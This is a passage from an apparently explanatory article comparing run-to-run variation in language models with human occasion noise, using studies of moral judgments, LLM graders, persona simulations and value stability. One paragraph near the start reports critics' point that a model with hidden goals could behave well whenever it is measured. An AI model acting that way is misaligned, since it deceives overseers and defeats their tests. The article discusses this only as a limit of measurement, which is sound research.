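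Two other results from the paper don't measure sampling noise, though they seem to show inconsistency increasing with capability. In the first, researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, but the models ran at temperature zero from 4,096 different starting points, so the variance came from the starting points and not from random draws. The second is a survey in which some people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. It is evidence about people's impressions, not about behaviour, and only 11 people did the ranking.

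Critics objected that the paper's summary overemphasized the cases in which larger models were less consistent, when in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size. One of the researchers replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, but agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", which fits the data better.

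The word "incoherence" also drew criticism, because the measure is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" despite being right nearly all the time. The measure would also rate a broken model as perfectly "coherent" if it always gave the same wrong answer. The researchers accepted that the term had caused confusion and wrote of incoherence in errors in the revised versions, which makes it clearer that the measure concerns the composition of a model's errors and not their number. For comparisons with human occasion noise, the variance itself is more useful than its share, because a fall in bias alone can raise the share.

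The dispute was partly about what the results mean for AI safety. Hägele and colleagues see them as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Critics replied that a model with hidden goals could behave well whenever anyone was measuring it. A member of the team answered that such a model's failures would count as bias, and that measured trends are a better guide to advanced systems than thought experiments. But the measured trends can't include bias that appears only outside the tests. The revised post acknowledges that the method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives.

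### When the wording or context changes

Exact reruns don't show how a model's answers change with wording or context. In an early attempt to measure the effect of context on values, *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave models a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values after simulated conversations on different topics.

The study used two measures from research on people. *Rank-order stability* is whether individuals keep their positions relative to one another, so that the person who cares most about security in one context also does in the next. *Ipsative stability* is whether one individual's values keep the same order, for example with benevolence above power. A single model has no population to rank, but researchers can create one by having it play many characters.

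Models in the Mixtral, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and Qwen families were more stable than LLaMA-2 and Phi models. These models are old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. Like the test-retest correlation, rank-order stability rises when the individuals differ more from one another, so a model that exaggerates the differences between its characters could seem more stable without playing each one more consistently.

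Huang's study of moral dilemmas, described earlier, avoids this problem by measuring the spread of a single model's answers directly.

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) varied the context in another way. It asked models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate sentences from −10 to +10 for moral, grammatical or economic value. Each of 100 rounds used ten sentences drawn at random from a set of 68, so a typical sentence received about 15 ratings on each scale, each time alongside different sentences. The models always output the most likely word, so any spread in one sentence's ratings comes mainly from the other nine sentences, perhaps with a little rounding error, and not from sampling.

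Some ratings changed from round to round. Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings for "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" averaged −3.77. If each rating was a whole number, they must have included at least two different values and had a standard deviation of at least 0.4 points.

For moral ratings, most models' averages had a correlation of about 0.98 with the averages of human ratings, so noise can account for no more than about 4% of the variance in a model's averages. These averages are reliable, but averaging 15 independent ratings divides the noise variance by 15. In a single round, the noise variance could have been as much as 60% of the variance between sentences, so the correlation doesn't show that a single rating is reliable.

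Cho and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant details affect moral ratings. They wrote 17 sentences about different actions, such as donating a kidney to a stranger, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. The number of errors had no detectable effect on moral ratings in any of the 31 models for which they report this test. The test could have missed small effects because the actions differed so much from one another.

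Influence in the other direction was much stronger. Several open-weight models gave lower grammar ratings to correct sentences that described wrongdoing. In another set of sentences, which mentioned objects such as watches and cars, Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value should not have depended on morality, but they had a correlation of 0.73 with its moral ratings and only about 0.3 with the objects' actual prices.

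## Which varies more when both are measured the same way?

Some researchers conclude that language models vary far less than people, and others conclude that models vary more. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. The most common mistake is to ask one model a question many times, ask many people once each, and compare the two spreads. The variance of the people's answers is τ² + σ², where τ² comes from lasting differences between people and σ² from occasion noise. One model's reruns contain no differences between people, so their variance should be compared with σ² alone.

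The answer depends heavily on whether a model is compared with one person or with a crowd. Given the test-retest correlation of 0.66 for sacrificial dilemmas, one person who judged the same dilemma hundreds of times would show only 34% of the crowd's variance, or 58% of its standard deviation. A model that varied as much as this person would seem to lack most of the human variation if it were compared with the crowd.

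### Comparing reruns with a crowd

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, converted 258 psychology experiments into a common format so that they could give people and language models the same tasks. To find out whether reruns of a model could stand in for a group of participants, they compared the spread of each model's repeated answers at temperature 1 with the spread of answers across participants. The models showed less variability than the participants: 72% of the human figure for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. These results show that reruns can't stand in for a group, but they don't show that one person's repeated answers vary more than a model's, because the human figure includes differences between people.

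If the correlation of 0.66 also held for these tasks, GPT-5.2 would vary more than a person by both variance and standard deviation. Gemma 4 and Claude Opus would vary less, and the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro would depend on the measure. The true correlation may well be lower on tasks where people largely agree with one another. GPT-5.2 would vary less than a person if the correlation were below 0.48 (by standard deviation) or 0.28 (by variance).

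Wu and colleagues also report a human reliability of 0.93 for text tasks, but this doesn't measure how much one person's answers vary between occasions. They split participants into two halves and compared the halves' average answers. Averages over many people can be stable even if each person's answers vary. The team also repeated 15 of the experiments, but with new participants, so those results don't show how much individuals vary either.

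Reruns are also a poor guide to how much disagreement a model predicts among people, because a model can predict that people will disagree and still give nearly the same answer every time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the whole distribution of human answers to text tasks, its predictions had a median distance of 0.11 from the real distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for its repeated answers.

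Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, used a narrower human benchmark. They gave GPT-5-mini descriptions of 1,000 real European Social Survey respondents, based on 31 attributes such as country, age and personal values. The model answered 15 attitude questions as each person three times, in separate conversations. With the variance of people's own answers set to 1, the variance between the model's runs averaged 0.098. The 31 attributes left 0.808 of the variance in people's answers unexplained, so the model's run-to-run variance was 12% of that unexplained variance.

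The human residual includes both occasion noise and lasting opinions that the attributes fail to predict. Two people of the same age, country and values can disagree about immigration for decades. Suchecki and Florès did not retest the respondents, so they tried a range of assumed reliabilities. The retest correlation of 0.612 for single answers to general survey questions, mentioned earlier, is a reasonable stand-in for the missing reliability. Occasion noise would then have a variance of 0.388, and the model's run-to-run variance would be 25% of that, about twice the original figure. The standard deviation of the model's noise would be half that of a person's.

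GPT-5-mini therefore still looks steadier than people, unless the human correlation was above 0.90, which is unlikely for single survey answers. But the model received the same description and question each time, while a person's mood and circumstances change between occasions. Incidental changes to the prompt would probably have narrowed the gap. The gap also depends on the question. The model's run-to-run variance was 0.035 for life satisfaction but 0.263 for whether the country needs loyalty to its leaders.

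In Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha's *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), the human spread combines even more sources of variation. Forty people and 40 simulated sellers per model set a minimum price in each of 60 auctions. People's prices had a standard deviation of 23.25, compared with 7.60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 8.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.68 for GPT-4o. Each figure pools 2,400 prices, so it includes differences between sellers, reactions to the number of bidders, and learning from earlier profits. People kept raising their prices as the number of bidders grew, to an average of nearly 40 with ten bidders, while the models levelled off between 20 and 26, so part of the wider human spread reflects strategy rather than inconsistency.

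The researchers also ran every version of the auction three times with each model, and the price sequences from different runs had correlations above 0.99. The people played only once, so there is no comparable human figure. The models' narrow range of prices came partly from the prompt. When the researchers showed the models the first 30 rounds of a real person's prices and asked them to continue in the same way, the variety of their prices roughly doubled but remained below the human level.

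### Why test-retest correlations don't transfer

A test-retest correlation depends on how much respondents differ from one another, so researchers can calculate one for a single model only by having it play many characters.

Two questions from the persona study show how misleading this can be. Variances are again in units of the variance of people's answers:

| Question | Variance between runs | Total variance | Correlation between runs | Identical answers |
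|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | 0.045 | 0.128 | 0.65 | 92% |
| Religiosity | 0.046 | 0.656 | 0.93 | 52% |

GPT-5-mini was equally noisy on the questions about political interest and religiosity, but its correlation was much lower for political interest. It answered "quite interested" for nearly 90% of the characters, so even a little noise was large compared with the differences between them, whereas the characters differed much more in religiosity. Counting identical answers makes the model look steadier on political interest, partly because the religiosity question has more answer options and so more opportunities for small changes. The model's average correlation over all 15 questions was 0.825, compared with 0.66 for people judging dilemmas, but this comparison alone doesn't show that the model is steadier.

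The same problem undermines a study that reached the opposite conclusion, that models are less stable than people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave 60 people personality questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, and ran four models 100 times each on the same questionnaires. They calculated test-retest correlations for the people, which ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, and variances for the models. They wrote that individual participants' variance "approached zero", which a correlation can't show.

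To compare the two, we can convert people's correlations into within-person variances by multiplying 1 − *r* by the variance of scores across people. For extraversion, the correlation was 0.889, and GPT-4o's scores had a variance of 5.08 on a scale from 12 to 60. People would be as noisy as GPT-4o if the standard deviation across people were √(5.08/0.111), or 6.8 points, and noisier if it were larger. The standard deviation at which people and the model would be equally noisy is 3.0 points for GPT-4o's agreeableness and 11.1 points for the neuroticism of Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

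A standard deviation of about 8 points in people's scores on every trait is plausible for a scale of this length. If that were the spread, GPT-4o would be steadier than the average participant on extraversion and agreeableness, and Llama 3.1-8B would be noisier than the average participant on neuroticism. So some models may be steadier than people and others less steady. The participants had also answered several versions of the same questionnaire on one day, which may have made their answers easier to remember and repeat two weeks later. The models started each run with no memory of earlier ones.

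### Flip rate and spread as common measures

The flip rate and the spread of repeated answers avoid this problem because they describe a single respondent. For numerical answers, the spread is the variance of repeated answers to one item, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1. Researchers can calculate it directly from a model's many runs and estimate it for people from duplicate answers, such as those judges give to duplicate cases.

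Flip rates suit yes-or-no verdicts. As before, a model that says yes with probability *p* on every run has a flip rate of

$$F = 2p(1-p)$$

If *p* is the probability of the more common answer, we can solve for it:

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{1-2F}}{2}$$

About 14% of people's ratings of sacrificial dilemmas crossed the midpoint within a week or so. A model with the same flip rate would have a *p* of about 0.92 and would give its less common answer about once in 13 runs. For a one-word answer at temperature 1, this corresponds to a gap of 2.5 between the scores for "yes" and "no".

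The conversion assumes the two answers are independent. This is true of separate runs of a model, but a person may remember the first answer. If people repeated a remembered answer half the time and otherwise judged the case afresh, an observed flip rate of 14% would mean that fresh judgments flip 28% of the time, and *p* would be 0.83. The conversion also assumes *p* stays the same between the two occasions, so a lasting change of mind would count as noise.

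People could also choose a neutral rating, and another 11% of their ratings moved onto or off that midpoint. If people who felt neutral had to choose a side and did so at random, about half of these changes would become flips, and the flip rate would be at least 19%. A model that has to answer yes or no should therefore be compared with people who have to do the same.

Finally, a *p* of 0.92 may not describe any actual person or question. If people never flipped on half the dilemmas and flipped 28% of the time on the other half, the average would still be 14%, but *p* would be 1 for the first half and 0.83 for the second. Researchers should calculate flip rates for each question before averaging them.

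Flip rates miss changes in strength that don't cross the midpoint, but a measure of spread captures them. However, the same spread can have different causes. One CogGym task was to look at a picture of pirates who walked past a map without taking it, and rate how likely they were to know already where the treasure was. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the scene correctly and answered 80 to 85 out of 100, close to the human average of 82. In others, it answered 20 to 30. The model seems to misread the picture sometimes, but variance alone wouldn't distinguish this from uncertainty about what the pirates knew.

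### What the duplicate studies repeated

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how consistently AI models grade other models' work. For each of 29 tasks, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the same two responses 50 times. The flip rate, the share of runs that went against the model's own majority verdict, averaged 13.6%. That is close to the 14% for people's moral judgments, but the flip rate isn't the chance that two runs disagree. A model that gives its majority verdict 86.4% of the time on every task would disagree with itself in 23% of pairs of runs.

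The models were much more consistent on some tasks than on others, which lowers this figure. Minority verdicts made up 2.9% of runs on the 14 easier tasks and 23.6% on the 15 harder ones. Ignoring ties, this puts the rate at which two runs disagreed somewhere between about 14% and 21%. Some of that disagreement came from changes in context, because Yagubyan randomized which response appeared first.

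Yagubyan compares the models' self-consistency of 86% with agreement rates of 81% and 66% from two projects in which people compared chatbots' answers. Those rates measure agreement between different people, so their closest counterpart is the 76% agreement between the two models. Even that comparison favors the models, because their verdicts were majorities over 50 runs, which removes most of the sampling noise, while each human verdict was a single judgment. The study includes no figure for how often people change their verdict when they grade the same pair twice.

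The human baseline in Feng, Wang and colleagues' *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) has the same problem. This team, unrelated to the auction researchers, introduced SAGE, a test in which a model compares two answers twice, once in each order. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 models, gave incompatible verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. The rates for 20 graduate students were 14.5% and 33.2%. But the researchers gave the two orders to different students, so that no one would remember their first verdict, and the human rates therefore include differences between people.

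The ranking would reverse if students were consistent enough from one occasion to the next. As the fingerprint study showed, the ratio of disagreement with oneself to disagreement with others is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the test-retest correlation across people. Students would contradict themselves less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard pairs if *r* was above 0.25, and on the easy pairs if it was above 0.50. The correlation was about 0.3 for fingerprint examiners and 0.66 for moral dilemmas, so students could easily be more consistent than the best model on the hard pairs. They would almost certainly be more consistent than Llama 3.1-8B, which gave incompatible verdicts on 57% of those pairs.

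In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), participants read everyday dilemmas from Reddit and chose one of four courses of action, each representing a different value. Five of the dilemmas appeared again in the same session with the options reordered. The 47 participants who passed enough attention checks chose the same action both times in 69.4% of cases.

People changed 31% of their answers within about two hours, but we can't compare this directly with the 14% for moral dilemmas, because four options give more ways to change an answer and many of the changes may have been between two reasonable courses of action. If participants had one favourite option and chose evenly among the others, they would have picked the favourite about 83% of the time.

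Carelessness probably contributed too. These participants failed 8.1% of the attention checks, which told them which option to choose. Someone answering at random would pass a quarter of such checks, so people may have answered about 11% of questions at random. If they were equally careless with the duplicates, they would have given the same answer about 81% of the time when paying attention, and changed the other 19% of answers for other reasons. These figures are all approximate because each person had only five duplicates.

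The study has no matching figure for the models. Huang and colleagues ran them at or near temperature zero and averaged the results over five versions of the prompt. They also tested four models at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, and found no significant change in how often the models chose each value. Individual answers could still have changed, since a model that switched from security to benevolence in one scenario and from benevolence to security in another would have the same totals.

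The study also makes a more appropriate comparison, between differences among models and differences among people. The ten models' overall patterns of choices were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. But the random error in a person's pattern is about twelve times as large, because each person's pattern came from about 107 choices and most of the models' patterns came from 15,000 questions. People probably do differ more from one another than these models do, but by less than the correlations suggest.

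### Averaging one model or several

As with people's guesses, averaging one model's answers removes only its noise, while averaging several models also reduces the errors specific to each. Suppose *M* models each answer a factual question *n* times. Let β be the error they all share, τ² the variance of their lasting differences and σ² the variance of their sampling noise. The expected squared error of the overall average is

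$$\beta^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Mn}$$

If β² = 4, τ² = 2 and σ² = 1, a single answer has an expected squared error of 7. Averaging endless reruns of one model reduces it to 6, while averaging one answer from each of three models reduces it to 5. Averaging cannot reduce it below 4. For comparison, averaging endless guesses from one person reduced error about as much as averaging one guess each from 1.5 to 2 people.

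Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, tested both kinds of averaging with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 960 prompts and eight estimation tasks. Five tasks involved rough estimates of large quantities, and three used anonymized financial data. Both kinds of averaging made the estimates more accurate, and the largest improvement lowered the average percentage error by 37 points. With only eight tasks, a few wildly wrong answers could account for much of the gain, so it is hard to say how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

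Combining models brings smaller gains when they make the same mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people well or badly on the same experiments. In the SAGE study, combining the verdicts of three strong models reduced inconsistency by 7% on easy pairs and 2% on hard pairs, compared with the best of the three alone. For three weaker models, the reductions were 13% and 4%. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Having several copies of one model debate before judging usually made its verdicts less consistent. For a small Qwen3 model, the share of incompatible verdicts on easy pairs rose from 13% to 33%.

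Moral questions may have no correct answer to measure these gains against, in which case repeated runs only give a better estimate of the model's usual verdict. Yagubyan found that a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. It took about three runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. If every question had been equally noisy, three runs would have been enough for 95%. The extra runs were needed because of a minority of close calls, and for the harder questions even 50 runs did not reach 95%.

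### A matched experiment

None of these studies measures flip rates for both people and models on the same questions. An experiment to compare them could use 40 moral questions, ranging from easy cases to close calls. Each question would require a yes or no answer, with no neutral option, and then a rating from 0 to 100 of how acceptable the action is. About 300 people would answer all 40 questions in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Between sessions, the researchers would change the order of the questions and incidental details such as names.

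Each model would answer the same sets of questions. For every participant's session, the researchers would open a fresh conversation and ask the questions in the order that participant saw them. The model's earlier answers could then influence later ones within a session, as a person's can, but nothing would carry over to the next session. This would produce 900 sessions per model, with the same changes of order and detail that people experienced. The researchers would also run one of these sessions 50 times unchanged, to separate sampling noise from variation caused by the changes of context. They would use the model's default settings and finish quickly enough to avoid a model update.

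The main result would be the flip rate for each question, calculated in the same way for people and models as the share of pairs of answers that disagree. If a model says yes in *k* of *n* runs, this share is

$$\hat F = \frac{2k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}$$

A model that says yes in 46 of 50 runs, for example, has a flip rate of 15%. With 300 people and 40 questions, the margin of error for the average human flip rate would be about one percentage point. The researchers should also report how much flip rates vary from person to person, because a model could be steadier than the average person and still fall well within the human range.

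A low flip rate could mean that a model has little noise or that it strongly prefers one answer. The ratings would help distinguish the two. If a person's ratings of a case average 55 and a model's average 90, the model will flip less often even if its ratings vary just as much. The researchers should therefore also compare the variance of the ratings, and compare flip rates on questions where the person's and the model's average ratings are equally far from 50.

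The third session would show how much of the change in people's answers is lasting, so the researchers could remove that part from the estimate of noise. They couldn't remove the effect of memory, which probably makes people's answers more alike from one session to the next. If a model still flipped less often than people, we could be fairly confident it was steadier. If it flipped more often, the difference might come from people remembering what they said last time.

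## Do human values look stable because we see only one life?

Memory complicates more than the comparison with language models. It also raises a doubt about whether people's values are as stable as retest studies suggest. The argument goes as follows:

1. Researchers can run a language model many times from the same state, and the spread of its answers shows how much the process behind them varies.
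2. Nobody can do this with a person, who has only one trajectory.
3. A person's later answers depend partly on their earlier ones, because of carry-over.
4. Carry-over makes the answers agree with one another, even when the first answer could easily have been different.
5. Agreement between a person's answers over time therefore doesn't show that reruns of that person would agree.

As an extreme case, suppose a fifteen-year-old hears the trolley problem for the first time and is equally likely to say yes or no. Whichever answer they give, they remember it and repeat it for life. Their flip rate will be zero, but two reruns of their life from age fifteen would disagree half the time. Real people may be nothing like this, but we can't infer from stable answers within one life that a rerun would produce the same answers.

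The theory of psychological testing has long relied on an imaginary experiment in which a person takes the same test endlessly under identical circumstances. The person's true score is the average of all the results. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* explains that the distribution of those results is the person's "propensity distribution". To explain how the repeats could be independent, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld imagined asking a Mr Brown the same question repeatedly and erasing his memory after each answer.

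Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, defend this as a useful "thought model" but accept that experiments on human beings can't test it. Even if someone gets the same score twice, memory or practice could have affected the second score. Ellis (2021), in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, shows that without further assumptions, data from a single sitting can't even refute the claim that people's scores contain no noise.

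### What would a rerun of a person be?

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined a more complete reset in an argument about free will, which Buchak sets out in *Free Acts and Chance*. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing about the world up to that moment determines what she will do. After she decides, God returns the universe to exactly its state before her decision and lets events run again, repeating this a thousand times. Van Inwagen expects Alice to lie in some replays and tell the truth in others, with the share of lies settling toward some value, such as 30%. He infers that her actual choice was a matter of chance, and therefore not free.

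Whether or not he is right about freedom, the replay gives "rerun" an exact meaning. If Alice judged the trolley case and said yes in 30% of replays, her answers in any two replays would differ 42% of the time.

Buchak objects that the share need not settle. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, which applies only if each replay has the same definite probability of a lie, and that is what he is trying to establish. Alice might lie once, tell the truth 9 times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times, and so on. The share of lies would then swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever. This problem doesn't arise for a language model, because its software calculates a probability for each word. To speak of a person's flip rate across reruns, we have to assume that a similar probability exists, as the calculations below do.

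If the past and the laws of physics determine what people do, an exact replay also can't test stability, because it will always produce the same answer, even when that answer is a wild guess about pearls in a glass. A language model would likewise repeat itself if every run used the same random seed. A more useful rerun restores the person but lets incidental details vary, such as the weather or who they met on the way.

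Someone has to decide which details are incidental, so there is no single correct rerun. Ellis makes a similar point about true scores. If researchers measure a child's height on one random day in a five-year period, then by the textbook definition the child's true height is the average over all five years, not the height on that day.

The starting point matters just as much. A rerun that starts a minute before the question keeps every opinion the person has already formed, while one that starts at age fifteen could also change their friends, their job and the books they read. All instances of a language model start from the same trained weights, so their closest human counterpart is a rerun from adulthood. Reruns from childhood are more like training the model again with different random choices along the way.

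### Why a high correlation can mislead

The formula for the test-retest correlation assumes that a person's occasion noise is independent each time, which *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* lists among the assumptions of classical test theory. Suppose instead that the noise on two occasions has a correlation of *c*. This could come from carry-over, or from a mood or outlook that lasts. The covariance between a person's two answers is then τ² + *c*σ², and the test-retest correlation becomes

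$$r = \frac{\tau^2 + c\,\sigma^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If τ² and σ² are equal, a *c* of 0.6 gives a correlation of 0.8, while independent noise gives 0.5. A researcher who observes 0.8 and assumes the noise is independent will conclude that lasting differences between people account for 80% of the variance, when they actually account for 50%.

Reruns with fresh noise would have a correlation of τ²/(τ² + σ²). If we call this *R*, the formula becomes *r* = *R* + *c*(1 − *R*), which we can solve for *R*:

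$$R = \frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

The table applies this to the correlation of 0.66 for moral dilemmas. The last column shows the typical gap between two reruns' answers on the seven-point scale, again assuming that answers have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Correlation of noise between occasions (*c*) | Correlation between reruns (*R*) | Typical gap between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 1.65 points |
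| 0.2 | 0.58 | 1.84 points |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 2.13 points |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 2.33 points |
| 0.66 | 0 | 2.83 points |

All five rows would produce the same retest data. In the last row, people have no lasting differences, and two reruns of one person would differ as much as two strangers do.

Researchers can rule out some of these possibilities by varying the time between occasions. If correlated noise fades, the retest correlation will fall as the gap grows, as it did for the casino players. But this method cannot detect noise that never fades, because τ² and *c*σ² appear in the formula only as a sum. It cannot, for example, distinguish a view that someone adopted by accident at fifteen and kept for life from one they were always going to hold.

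### Slow drift

Answers can also stay close together without any influence from earlier answers, if the outlook behind them changes slowly. Suppose a person's outlook deviates from its long-run average by *d*, and each deviation keeps 95% of the previous one:

$$d_t = 0.95\,d_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here *u* is a new random change at each step. If the deviations have a long-run variance of σ², answers *k* steps apart have a correlation of 0.95^*k*, and the mean squared difference between them is

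$$2\sigma^2\,(1 - 0.95^k)$$

The mean squared difference between neighbouring answers is 0.1σ², only 5% of the 2σ² between two independent runs. If two runs typically differed by 2 points, neighbouring answers would typically differ by 0.45 points. Someone who saw only neighbouring answers would think the person's views hardly changed.

A longer record would correct this impression, but the length needed depends on how long each step lasts. If a step lasts a day, a year of daily answers will show on average about 90% of the variance across independent runs. If a step lasts a year, ten annual answers will show about 17% of it and sixty will show about 56%. With drift that slow, even a complete record of someone's adult life would usually understate how differently that life could have gone.

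Reruns that split from a shared past start out in agreement and then move apart. After *k* steps, the mean squared difference between them is 2σ²(1 − 0.95^(2*k*)), because each run has drifted independently for *k* steps. Ten steps after the split, the mean squared difference is 64% of its value for independent runs. Between one person's answers ten steps apart, it would be only 40% of that value. People therefore underestimate the difference between reruns if they judge it by how much someone has changed over the same period.

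### Variation over time and variation across runs

Physicists call a process *ergodic* when averages over time match averages across many copies of it. The slow drift above is ergodic, so watching one run for long enough would eventually show everything that many runs could. The process in which the fifteen-year-old keeps an accidental answer is not ergodic, because watching that one life for longer would never reveal that the other answer was equally likely.

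A process can also vary over time without varying across runs. For example, a judge might always be lenient before lunch and harsh afterwards. The judge's rulings would change during each day, but rerunning the same hour would produce the same rulings.

Psychologists usually apply the idea to differences between people. In a 2004 article, Peter Molenaar used theorems about ergodic processes to argue that studies of such differences often can't explain what happens within one person. *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) restates the two conditions a normally distributed process must meet to be ergodic. Its statistical properties must stay stable over time, and every person must follow exactly the same dynamic model. If either condition fails, there is no general rule for inferring variation within a person from variation between people,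 or the reverse.

For example, *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* notes that faster people are often more accurate than slower people, but that an individual who tries to respond faster becomes less accurate. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, write that most, and perhaps all, psychological processes change over a lifespan, although some may be roughly stable for shorter periods.

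Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, looked for such mismatches in real data. One person's scores over time had two to four times the variance of a group's scores. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes an example from Fisher and colleagues' six samples. People who felt more fear than others also tended to avoid things more, but within some individuals fear and avoidance were unrelated, and a few people avoided things less when they were more afraid.

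Adolf and Fried replied in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that researchers can still generalize from groups to individuals if they account for the relevant differences between people and changes over time. For example, a randomized trial can estimate a drug's effect on the average person even though people differ.

These studies compare variation over time with variation across people. None of them could observe a third kind, variation across reruns of one person's life, but the differences between people limit how large it can be. The variance of answers across the population is the average variance across reruns plus the variance between people's typical answers, so the average variance across reruns can't exceed the total. If 95% of people give the same answer to a moral question, two random people will disagree 9.5% of the time, and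 two reruns of the same person can't disagree more often than that, averaged over people. On a question that divides people evenly, reruns might disagree anywhere from never to half the time. The one-life argument therefore matters most for contested values, and gives little reason to think that an ordinary person could easily have ended up approving of cruelty for fun.

This limit assumes that the person's society stays much the same across the reruns. But a society also has only one history, and its consensus can depend on that history. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, note that over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later, the view was so rare that a major national survey had dropped the question.

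### Perhaps people return to a settled point

On a rival account, people's values look stable because they are stable. Each person has a settled position on a question, passing influences push their answers away from it, and later answers return to it without help from memory. Someone who cares deeply about fairness might give a harsh answer when tired and a typical one the following week, even if they have forgotten the first. Reruns would show the same small variation around that position.

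Kiley and Vaisey compared this account with one in which people keep building on their latest view. In their *settled dispositions* model, each answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a temporary influence. In their *active updating* model, each answer is the previous answer plus a new influence, which then becomes part of the baseline. If the settled model is right, the first two answers predict the third equally well. If people actively update, the second answer contains everything useful in the first. Kiley and Vaisey tested this with the equation

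$$\text{E}(y_3) = \alpha + \varphi\beta\,y_2 + (1-\varphi)\beta\,y_1$$

where β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of that prediction due to the second answer. Settled dispositions give a φ of 0.5, and pure updating without measurement error gives a φ of 1.

They applied the test to 183 items in the US General Social Survey, which interviewed the same people three times over four years. For most items φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% of items showed no evidence of updating. For example, 2,259 people said in all three interviews whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion, and 257 of them changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all the changes had been temporary, about half of these people, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact 147 did, so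 only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds lastingly. Vaisey and Kiley's later study, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), used a different statistical method on more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence for settled dispositions.

The results are also evidence against one form of carry-over, in which people remember their last survey answer and try to repeat it. Kiley and Vaisey point out that people doing this wouldn't keep switching back and forth between answers. On the many questions where people did keep switching, memory of the previous interview can't explain much of the stability.

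Fleeson's research on personality is perhaps the best evidence that behaviour can vary a lot around a stable centre. For *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality: Traits as Density Distributions of States* (2001), Fleeson collected repeated reports of people's behaviour over two to three weeks of everyday life. The typical person regularly behaved at nearly every level of each of the Big Five traits, and was sometimes very outgoing and sometimes very reserved, for example. But the centre of each person's distribution was almost perfectly stable. How much a person varied was also stable, and for extraversion it partly reflected how strongly they reacted to the situation.

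People's reports can vary widely between occasions while their averages stay nearly constant, because averaging reduces noise. Suppose the variance within each person is twice the variance between people. Single reports from two occasions would then have a correlation of only 0.33. If people made five reports a day with independent noise, their averages for two different weeks would have a correlation of 0.95. On this view, a single life gives us many draws from the same distribution, and two separate weeks are much like two reruns.

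### How far does the evidence for settled values go?

Neither line of research rules out slow drift. Fleeson's participants kept roughly the same lives throughout the study, and two or three weeks is too short to show much of a drift that takes decades. They also reported their behaviour, and someone can be talkative one day and quiet the next without their values changing.

The survey test covers four years, but noise in the answers makes slow drift hard to detect. If neighbouring interviews have a correlation of *r*₁ and the first and third interviews have a correlation of *r*₂, the expected value of φ is

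$$\varphi = \frac{r_1(1-r_2)}{(1-r_1)(r_1+r_2)}$$

Suppose nobody has a settled point of their own, occasion noise makes up 40% of the variance in answers, and the rest comes from an outlook that keeps 95% of its deviation from one interview to the next. The two correlations would be 0.57 and 0.54, giving a φ of 0.55. That is well within the range Kiley and Vaisey found for most items, yet after thirty years a person's outlook would correlate at only 0.46 with where it began. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5. Their results are strong evidence against rapid lasting change, but they are consistent with either a settled point or a slowly moving one.

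Longer studies find some change. In the Dutch panel described earlier, people's lasting values correlated at about 0.8 over twelve years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, and that longer ones increasingly show changes after major life transitions. Its analysis of six long-running panels allows for both early influences and later change.

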